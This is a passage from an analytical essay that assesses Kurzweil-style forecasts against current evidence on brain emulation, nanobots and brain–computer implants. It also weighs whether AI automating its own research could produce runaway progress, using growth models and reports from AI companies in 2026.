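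These numbers also change over time. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect whole groups of neurons, change how strongly cells respond. Learning alters the connections over longer periods, so an emulation can't form new memories without rules for those changes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models still leave out neuromodulation. Recordings of living neurons can supply some of the missing numbers, but different sets of numbers can often fit the same recording.

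### From the worm to the human brain

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | The whole nervous system, in about ten worms | Reproduced basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | Reproduced some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
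| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain | Predicted activity during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Simulated parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Run at full scale with mostly guessed wiring |

John White and his colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has an emulation that reproduces the worm's full behaviour. Computing power was not the obstacle. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, who led the work on the brain emulation report, writes that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons.

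The main obstacle is setting the numbers in the equations. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons while it is held still and less than a third while it crawls. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and no current software can follow its body through all its twists. Schons concludes that the worm is unusually awkward to study, and that the failure to emulate it is weak evidence about larger animals. He is right that a small nervous system isn't necessarily easy to study, but the worm does show that researchers can have a complete map for decades without being able to turn it into a working copy.

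Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024, researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult female, which has roughly 50 million synapses. That year, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the map to model how a fly responds to sugar. They sent simulated signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron's firing depended on its inputs, the strengths of its connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced a simple act of grooming.

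The modellers did not have to specify which neurons form the feeding circuit. Wiring and a simple rule seem to be enough for a reflex like this one. But most of the simulated brain stayed silent, and the model did not reproduce flight, learning or courtship. Those behaviours probably depend more on the chemicals and learning rules it left out. Philip Shiu, who led the modelling, is a co-author of the emulation report, so the report's account of this success isn't independent.

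The MICrONS project published its map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but it has 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's. The team had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the data especially useful for linking structure to behaviour. But software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A neural network trained on recordings of this kind could predict the neurons' responses to new videos. It is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because it learned from the neurons' activity and not from their wiring.

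Larger mouse projects are under way. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

The largest model of a human brain is more useful for learning about computers than about brains. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, but the scan couldn't show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Schons estimates that a better-designed run with very simple neurons would need about 20,000 processors, far fewer than the largest AI data centres have. The processors would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and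 from one another.

### What an emulation would cost

Most of the effort in brain mapping has gone into correcting places where software wrongly joined two neurons or split one. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the map another $7–21 billion. It expected the project to take up to seventeen years.

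Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says reduces the correction work about eightyfold. That would lower Wellcome's estimate of the correction cost to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons writes in one place that a mouse map could now take five years and $100 million, and in another that the first such map would cost in the low hundreds of millions, which fits this calculation better.

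Expansion microscopy may also help. It swells brain tissue to up to twenty times its size, making synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. It also lets researchers mark particular molecules in colour, which could supply some of the information missing from a wiring map. The research organisation E11 Bio is using it to give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, which makes neurons easier to tell apart.

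Schons gives these estimates for the first emulations:

| Brain | Cost | Date | His margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Between 2029 and 2034 | Depends on funding and some technical advances |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Up to ten times the cost and ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Up to ten times the cost and 20 to 50 years later |

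He calls the budgets and dates for the human brain optimistic. They depend on success with a small brain first and assume that mapping gets cheaper. At today's prices, he expects a first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion, more than his main estimate for the entire emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts success a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists helped write the emulation report, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

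Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A copy of a particular person, including their memories, would come later, if at all. Kurzweil's date for uploading, the end of the 2030s, is about ten years earlier than an optimistic date for generic emulation, which is an easier task.

### How fast the tools are improving

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the resolution of noninvasive brain scanners, measured by volume, was doubling every year. At the time, functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, could distinguish areas one to three millimetres across. Twenty doublings would make its resolution about a million times finer by volume, or a hundred times finer in each direction. By 2025 it would have distinguished areas a hundredth to three hundredths of a millimetre across, about the size of a neuron's cell body. Noninvasive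 scanners still can't distinguish individual neurons.

Other measures of brain research have also improved exponentially, but more slowly. The doubling and halving times below follow from figures in the emulation report, its summary and Schons's essay.

| Measure | Change | Time to double, or halve for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of recording from neurons | About a hundredfold from 2008 to 2025 | 2.6 years |
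| Ability to acquire brain data | Fivefold a decade since the 1980s | 4.3 years |
| Neurons in the largest complete adult connectome | From 302 in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024 | 4.3 years |
| Cost of mapping one neuron | From $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 recently | 5.3 years |

The fivefold figure comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). At that rate, the gain over twenty years is twenty-fivefold, compared with a millionfold from yearly doubling. The cost of reading DNA, Kurzweil's favourite comparison, halved about every year and a half between 1990 and 2004. If the largest complete map kept doubling every 4.3 years, it would cover a whole mouse brain in the early 2060s and a human brain early in the next century.

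These trends could change quickly. If PATHFINDER's eightyfold saving holds up in large projects, that single advance would equal more than six halvings of the correction cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding might also speed up progress.

A large budget doesn't guarantee results. Henry Markram, founder of the Blue Brain Project, said in 2009 that researchers could simulate a human brain within ten years. In 2013 he helped start the European Union's Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of about €1 billion. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

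Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that researchers would understand every brain region in detail within two decades has failed. Zanichelli and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably infer a circuit's function from its structure, or say which biological details matter. In 2010 Kurzweil again placed the goal two decades away, but described it as understanding the brain's "basic principles of operation", which makes success easier to claim and harder to test.

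### How much of the brain is in the genome

Kurzweil is confident that people can understand the brain partly because the human genome is small once compressed. He estimates its compressed size at about 50 million bytes, assigns slightly more than half of that to the brain, and concludes that the brain's initial design can't be more complicated than that. The cerebellum, for example, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, so the genome needs to describe the module only once.

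The biologist PZ Myers attacked this reasoning in 2010. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed working out the brain from its genome, only using the genome to set a limit on how complex the brain's design could be. Myers answered in a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, that the genome can't set such a limit because development adds information at every step as parts of the growing body interact. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

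Kurzweil is right that interactions alone don't lengthen the shortest description of a result. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi. Likewise, if proteins and cells follow fixed chemical laws, they can build something very intricate from a short description. That description must include the laws and the contents of the fertilised egg as well as the genome, but Kurzweil argues that the egg's machinery adds little.

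Myers is right that some of the information that shapes a brain comes from outside the genome, part of it from chance. He points out that the genome doesn't specify the branches of each neuron, and that differences in branching matter. But identical twins, who share a genome, both have working brains even though their fine wiring differs. A generic brain needs variation among its neurons, but not a particular pattern of variation. Myers's objection is therefore much stronger against uploading, which has to copy one person's pattern, than against reverse engineering.

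The rest of the brain's information comes from experience. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella objects that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its surroundings. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. Kurzweil accepts that experience increases the information in a brain about a billionfold, and thinks a machine could learn in the same way. Language models partly support this, since the program that trains one is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of weights it produces. They show that a short program and a great deal of data can produce impressive abilities, but not that anyone has found the brain's equivalent of that program.

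A short program can be hard to find. One can generate the digits of pi, but someone who saw only the digits, with no idea where they came from, might never discover it. Myers's best criticism is that Kurzweil never measured how much scientists already knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn, so he had no basis for a date.

Novella sides mostly with Myers. He doubts that repeated modules simplify the task as much as Kurzweil thinks, because each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain. Researchers have had the most success with areas such as the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that mirrors the field of view. Nobody knew how a pattern of connections stores a word and its meaning. Novella also suggests that the genome project was unusually well suited to exponential progress, because the last tenth of the sequence was no harder than the first.

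He also cited speech recognition as a technology in which each improvement was harder than the last, but within a few years neural networks had made it far more accurate. When progress with one method gets harder, a new method may make it easier again.

### Emulation without understanding

Cannon proposes scanning a brain and emulating it without understanding how it works. This assumes that thought doesn't depend on carbon itself and that scans will capture the brain's activity over time as well as its structure. He cites functional MRI as a sign of progress, but it can't resolve single neurons, and the scans that show every synapse require a dead brain.

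On this point, Kurzweil is closer to the sceptics. He grants that uploading a brain without understanding it is possible in theory, but writes that in practice it "is unlikely to work". Programmers must choose what to copy. For a chemical at a synapse, they might need the total amount, the position of the molecules or their shape, and he thinks they need a tested theory of the brain to know which.

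Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies to find out which details a model needs to predict behaviour correctly. Researchers could then look for a general rule that links a neuron's structure to what it does, and apply it to larger brains in which they can't record every cell. This approach has had a small success with the fly's feeding circuit, but nobody knows whether a rule learned from flies or fish would hold in the human cortex.

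If it did, researchers might emulate a brain before they understood it. They could then study the emulation by switching off any neuron, repeating an experiment exactly and seeing what changed, which they can't do in a living brain.

An emulation in the late 2040s would come too late to produce human-level AI by 2029, but AI could help build the emulation, and it already helps trace neurons. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has tracing. Emulation takes dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them involve preparing brain tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows.

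## Whether brains and machines can be joined at the scale forecast

The merger Kurzweil forecasts depends on the last two of his six conditions, nanobots and the joining of brains to machines. It has to work inside a living brain without injuring the person, whereas researchers can base an emulation on a dead brain cut into slices.

### The design in the 2005 book

Kurzweil's nanobots would be no wider than a red blood cell, which is seven or eight micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. Billions of them would sit in the brain's capillaries and form a wireless network with one another and with outside computers. They would detect when nearby neurons fire, and could also make those neurons fire or prevent them from firing. They would create virtual reality by blocking signals from the senses and substituting artificial ones. They could also extend the mind by linking neurons that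 have no natural connection and connecting neurons to programs running elsewhere.

Kurzweil prefers placing robots in the brain to using surgical implants, which reach only one or a few places. Robots could occupy billions of positions, and the user could order them all to leave.

The main obstacle he discusses is the blood–brain barrier. Tightly packed cells line the brain's capillaries and let through oxygen, glucose and a few other small molecules, while keeping out bacteria and many toxins. Kurzweil suggests several ways past it:

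- Make the robot less than 20 nanometres wide, so that it slips through. He considers this the least practical option, because a machine about a hundred carbon atoms across could do very little.
- Keep the robot in the capillary and push a thin arm through the wall. Almost every neuron lies within about 50 micrometres of a capillary.
- Keep the whole robot in the capillary and sense the neurons from there.
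- Break through the wall and reseal it afterwards, as the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas proposed.
- Open the barrier temporarily, for example with the sugar mannitol.
- Inject the robots directly into the brain.

Doctors have since used focused ultrasound to open the blood-brain barrier in patients, mainly to let drugs through. But an open barrier also admits the substances it normally keeps out, so the method suits a brief treatment better than a permanent network. The robot's arm would be 2,500 times as long as it was thick, like a human hair 20 centimetres long, and the robot would have to steer it between living cells. Sensing from the capillary is more plausible, since electrodes can detect a neuron's firing from about 50 micrometres away. Stimulating one chosen neuron from that distance is harder, because the current also reaches its neighbours.

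A rigid robot the size of a red blood cell could block a brain capillary. Many of these capillaries are no wider than the cell, which has to bend to get through.

Kurzweil had moved his date for nanobots from the 2020s to the 2030s by 2013, when he gave the later date in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, well before his 2024 book. His description of the robots has changed too. Miles reports in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* that Kurzweil expected them to be made from DNA strands. The molecule-sized robots he now describes might cross the blood-brain barrier, but he earlier objected that robots that small could do very little.

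### What the smallest robots can do

A nanobot of this kind has to do many things at once, and engineers have managed most of them only separately or in much larger machines. In December 2025, teams at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan described a robot measuring about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, which they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robot.

| Task | Kurzweil's plan in 2005 | The robot of 2025 |
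|---|---|---|
| Power | Fuel cells that use the body's glucose and oxygen | Solar cells that supply about 75 billionths of a watt |
| Movement | Swims through blood vessels | Swims by creating an electric field in the liquid around it |
| Sensing | Detects the firing of neurons | Measures temperature to within about a third of a degree |
| Computing | Runs changeable programs in cooperation with other robots | Runs simple programs on a tiny processor |
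| Communication | High-speed wireless network | Receives instructions as flashes of light and reports readings by wiggling under a microscope |
| Manufacture | Robots that help to build more robots | Batches made with chip-making methods, at about a cent each |

Fitting all this into one machine that is hard to see is a considerable achievement, but the robot still has about 17,000 times the volume of a sphere seven micrometres across, roughly the size of a blood cell. If machines shrink at the rate Kurzweil reported in 2005, by a factor of four in each dimension every decade, a robot with the same abilities would reach that size around 2049.

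It would also have to use far less power. Ten billion robots using 75 billionths of a watt each would consume 750 watts, while the whole brain runs on about 20. At a cent each, they would cost $100 million per person. Both figures should fall as the robots get smaller, but even tiny amounts of power and money per robot add up when one person needs billions of them.

The skull would block most of the light that powers these robots. An antenna the size of a blood cell also picks up ordinary wireless signals very poorly, because their radio waves are about 12 centimetres long. Designers would probably have to use ultrasound or infrared light instead.

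In November 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a device that comes closer to the right size. They attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected these hybrids into mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the blood–brain barrier to an inflamed area, where near-infrared light from outside the head powered them to stimulate neurons. This is the best recent evidence for Kurzweil's design, because the immune cells got the devices across the barrier and hid them from the immune system. However, the devices can't compute, transmit what they sense or steer themselves. The programmable robot can do some of these things, but it is far too large for a capillary.

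### Drexler, Smalley and Jones on molecular machines

In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots to come from molecular manufacturing, an idea developed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In Kurzweil's account, a machine called an assembler moves a tiny robot arm inside a near vacuum. The arm's tip carries a reactive atom or molecular fragment to an exact position, where it bonds to the object being built. Trillions of these arms could build gears, motors and computers from a diamond-like form of carbon.

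The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such an assembler couldn't work. A typical reaction involves five to fifteen atoms, he wrote, so the assembler would need several "fingers" to control them all, and the fingers wouldn't fit. He also argued that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied in 2003 that his design used no such fingers, and pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein builders) already assemble molecules precisely.

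Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but answered that they need water and so can make only materials such as wood and flesh. Kurzweil sides with Drexler, citing the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov, who showed in 1984 that enzymes can work in solvents without water. Finally, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the desired way.

Living cells show that precise molecular assembly is possible, but not that Drexler's version would work, because a ribosome is a flexible molecule surrounded by water and his assembler is a stiff arm in a vacuum. Researchers can move single atoms with scanning-probe microscopes, and Ben Feringa, whose early molecular motor Kurzweil cites, shared a Nobel Prize in 2016 for work on molecular machines. But nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Kurzweil expected people to be using molecular assembly against poverty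 and disease by the 2020s. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he predicts in his 2024 book that people will master atom-by-atom placement in the 2030s.

The physicist Richard Jones raised a different difficulty in a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepts that cells are full of working nanomachines, but argues that they work because they are nothing like miniature factory machinery. At the nanometre scale, water feels as thick as syrup, surfaces stick together, and molecules constantly knock everything about. In water at body temperature, a loose particle ten nanometres wide moves about its own width every millionth of a second. Rigid gears with tight clearances are poorly suited to these conditions, whereas proteins are soft and use the jostling to fold and move.

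Kurzweil answers that stiff parts would solve the problem. Diamond-like parts bend so little that, according to the analyses he cites, they would be thousands of times as stable against thermal motion as biological parts. Drexler's assembler would also keep its machinery in a sealed chamber, away from the water. This answers much of Jones's objection for parts inside the casing. But parts that must touch blood or tissue, such as sensors, fuel inlets and propellers, would still be exposed, and proteins tend to coat foreign surfaces in the body.

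Jones gives good reasons to doubt one design but leaves room for softer ones. Kurzweil also mentions walking robots made of DNA and the possibility of using bacteria as ready-made machines. The dispute between Drexler and Smalley doesn't apply to the devices of 2025, because engineers made their electronics without placing atoms one at a time. If nanobots ever work in the brain, the assembler may prove to have been another unnecessary step.

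### What brain implants can do

Today's brain–computer interfaces work without nanobots or molecular manufacturing. Surgeons fit Neuralink's N1 implant, for example, into the skull, and a robot inserts thin, flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain. The electrodes record signals from neurons in the areas that control the hands and arms, and software turns those signals into cursor movements or typing.

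Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's compilation of Neuralink's announcements, says that several participants have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Some have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters.

Other groups have done better with speech. The figures below for the University of California teams come from trial reports in medical and scientific journals, each describing one participant.

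| Implant | Electrodes | People | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 in the brain | More than 30 by November 2026 | Up to 40 words a minute |
| University of California, Davis (2024) | 256 in the brain | 1 | About 32 words a minute, 97% of them correct |
| University of California, San Francisco (2023) | 253 on the brain's surface | 1 | 78 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong |
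| Synchron Stentrode | 16 inside a vein | 10 in its first two trials | Clicks and other simple commands |

People converse at about 150 words a minute. The Stentrode is the slowest of the four but the most similar to Kurzweil's plan, because surgeons deliver it through a blood vessel without opening the skull. It sits in a large vein that is thousands of times as wide as a nanobot.

Implants also fail in ways that software does not. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some of the threads pulled back from his brain after surgery in January 2024. Neuralink claims, according to Tesla Mag, that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the company made changes, and that its device has caused no serious adverse effects. These claims need confirmation in a full trial report.

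Such a report may eventually come from LINK, a pivotal trial that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Neuralink to begin in November 2026. Companies use pivotal trials to seek approval to sell a device. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible.

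All the implants in the table mainly read signals from the brain, but Kurzweil's merger also requires sending signals into it. He puts the body's sensory input, from touch, temperature and the internal organs, at a few hundred megabits per second. That is tens of millions of times the rate at which Neuralink's participants control a cursor.

### The gap in channels

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) surveyed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously had doubled about every seven years. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) and Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* repeat that figure.

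The pace may have increased. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) estimated a shorter doubling time, then added a reanalysis by Stevenson that gave 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

Suppose that a full merger needs ten billion channels, in line with Kurzweil's billions of nanobots. Today's best implants have about a thousand, so the number must grow ten-million-fold:

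log₂(10¹⁰ / 10³) ≈ 23 doublings

The table also includes an easier target, which is one channel for each "pattern recognizer", Kurzweil's term for the small groups of neurons that he thinks do the neocortex's work. He told Fortune that the neocortex contains about 300 million of them. Reaching that many channels would take 18 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to 300 million channels | Years to ten billion channels |
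|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Kurzweil's pace for brain scanning in 2005 | 18 | 23 |
| 2.6 years | Recording rates in the brain emulation report | 47 | 60 |
| 4.5 to 5.6 years | Stevenson's reanalysis | 82–102 | 105–130 |
| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording | 127 | 163 |

Even if the number of channels doubled every year, it would not reach ten billion until about 2049. To reach ten billion by 2045, it would have to double every ten months. At the pace Stevenson measured, the merger would come in the twenty-second century.

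These projections start from the thousand channels of a device that people live with, but their growth rates come from the best recordings in any experiment, many of them in animals. Starting from a record ten times as high would shorten the projected time by only 15 to 23 years at Stevenson's rates.

The trend could also slow down or speed up. Ten billion channels would take about ten million N1 implants, so nobody could reach that number by adding more of the same threads. A new method might bring a sudden jump, as Kurzweil's theory of successive paradigms predicts. Neuralink said in 2025 that it was aiming for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. That would be between four and five doublings in a few years, faster than Kurzweil's own pace but still about nineteen doublings short of ten billion.

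### Whether superhuman AI could close the gap

Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help solve these problems. Slides from the *Kavli Futures Symposium 2017* (2017) make a similar argument with a hypothetical choice. A funder could pay for ten years of brain research, or for two years of AI research followed by brain research that would yield at least as much knowledge in half the time.

The best reason not to treat the measured trend as a forecast is that Stevenson's data come from a period when people did nearly all the design work. An AI that could test thousands of electrode materials or nanobot designs in simulation might find one that human engineers would need decades to find.

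Trials in people are harder to speed up. Almost three years passed between Neuralink's first implant and permission to begin its pivotal trial, and that trial is for people whose illness justifies considerable risk. Healthy people would have reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety before accepting billions of permanent robots, including evidence that the robots still worked without causing harm after ten years. Good simulations could reduce the number of failed trials, but nobody can trust a simulation of long-term effects in the brain until it has been checked against real brains. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will have sixteen years to design, test and deploy the system before 2045.

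AI can help sooner by extracting more from the channels that already exist. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink is training its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants. In one experiment, Neuralink transferred a model trained on one participant to another, and it outperformed the second participant's existing software with 99% of its weights unchanged. If that result holds for more people, implants will begin to share one of the advantages that made language models possible, because each new user will benefit from everyone else's data.

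### Whether a merger needs so many channels

Ten billion channels may be far more than a useful connection requires. The speech implants decode whole sentences from about 250 electrodes. Cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received, have at most a couple of dozen electrodes, yet many users can follow conversation because the brain learns to interpret the crude signal.

A faster output channel might not help much either. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, speaking or playing a video game. If so, the best cursor implants already work near the limit of how fast their users can deliberately express themselves, and extra electrodes would mainly make control easier and more reliable.

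Kurzweil has also argued that connected devices need not be inside the body. He told Fortune in 2013 that smartphones were already "brain extenders", although he expected the direct connection in the 2030s. On this view, a person who consults a capable AI through glasses or an earpiece gets much of the practical benefit of a merger without surgery.

That makes some form of merger by 2045 quite likely, but Kurzweil predicted that most of a person's own thinking would take place outside the biological brain. Someone who receives answers from an AI through a narrow link still has to read or listen to them and understand them with an ordinary brain. A narrow link could support his forecast only if the machine part could remember, reason and decide on the person's behalf while exchanging very little with the rest of the mind. That would be hard to distinguish from having a very good assistant.

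## Whether AI that improves AI would produce runaway progress

Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's merger both rely on AI to speed up research. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. This creates a feedback loop that could either produce runaway progress or weaken over time.

### The standard growth model

Economists usually model technological progress as the result of two opposing effects. More research speeds it up, but researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so past progress makes further progress harder. The economist Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995:

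growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort. For AI, A can stand for the efficiency of software, meaning how much ability developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. The other two symbols set the strength of the two effects:

- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.7, ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
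- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as companies hire. If machines did all of it, doubling the efficiency of the software would let the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. R would then rise in proportion to A, and the formula, leaving out a constant, would become:

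growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take if the first took 4.5 months. The values in the first column come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and the others are invented.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
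|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 2 years |
| All nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 9 years |

By the end of the accelerating case, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that first took a year takes about five weeks. If the formula held forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

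Even in the fading case, progress could speed up sharply at first. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would become five times as fast, then take about 17 months to slow to its original pace. By then the software would be about 200 times as efficient as at the start.

Research effort could increase much more than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than present systems.

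### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, from historical data. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop would accelerate.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the margins of error were wide and, for two of the areas, included values below 1. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject, which is only a rough guide to how much work was done.

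Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get the values in the first column of the table. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate any of each other's work. The ratio of λ to β might still be right. But if λ were 0.7 and β were also halved, progress would take about 32 months, rather than 17, to become ten times as fast.

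The starting pace is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly software improvements, such as better algorithms, reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
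| Initial training, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 8 months |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 4 months |

Some improvements, including the transformer, help large models far more than small ones, so some past progress in algorithms may have depended on companies buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would be lower than it looks from history, and better algorithms might go unused until there was enough hardware to take advantage of them.

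Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training. They also treat each advance as if it only added more researchers of the same quality, although one brilliant researcher may find something that many mediocre ones would miss.

### Whether limited computing power would block the loop

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run their models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its products. A million artificial researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for computers to become available.

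Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing power. In their first model the two were good substitutes, so AI could keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. In their second, which assumed that experiments grow with the largest models, the two were almost perfect complements, so extra research labor would achieve very little without extra chips.

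Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and better predictions would weaken the bottleneck. But an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, so the question remains open.

More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. This doesn't remove the bottleneck if developers use the freed compute to train larger models and then need larger experiments to improve them.

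The time each cycle of improvement takes is another constraint. Training a leading model can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the accelerating case above takes sixteen days. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. It also identifies forms of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though nobody knows how far that approach can go.

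Acceleration can also stop because AI improves only part of the system. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's compute. If AI cut one process's compute to zero, the model would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in tasks where AI can quickly check whether a change has worked.

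Davidson and Houlden, who studied the speed and size of a possible explosion for the research organisation Forethought, treat the distance to the limits of software as a separate factor from r. Their model also includes the initial speed-up from automation and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. A value of r above 1 doesn't show how large an explosion would be, because r must eventually fall as software approaches its limits.

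### What happened inside AI companies in 2026

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By its index of AI-led research, which uses ratings made by its own models, the share of its research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

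OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. This is the company's own assessment, and its data showed that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI is aiming for a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

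AI can do a large share of the work of AI research without contributing much to progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks all the apples within its reach, after which its owner needs a taller robot.

METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which people train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and that they made only small contributions. The experiment measured what AI could add after people had found most of the improvements, so it may understate how useful AI is in less explored areas.

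Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single scale, and assumed that r was 1. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate without extra people or chips, a 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

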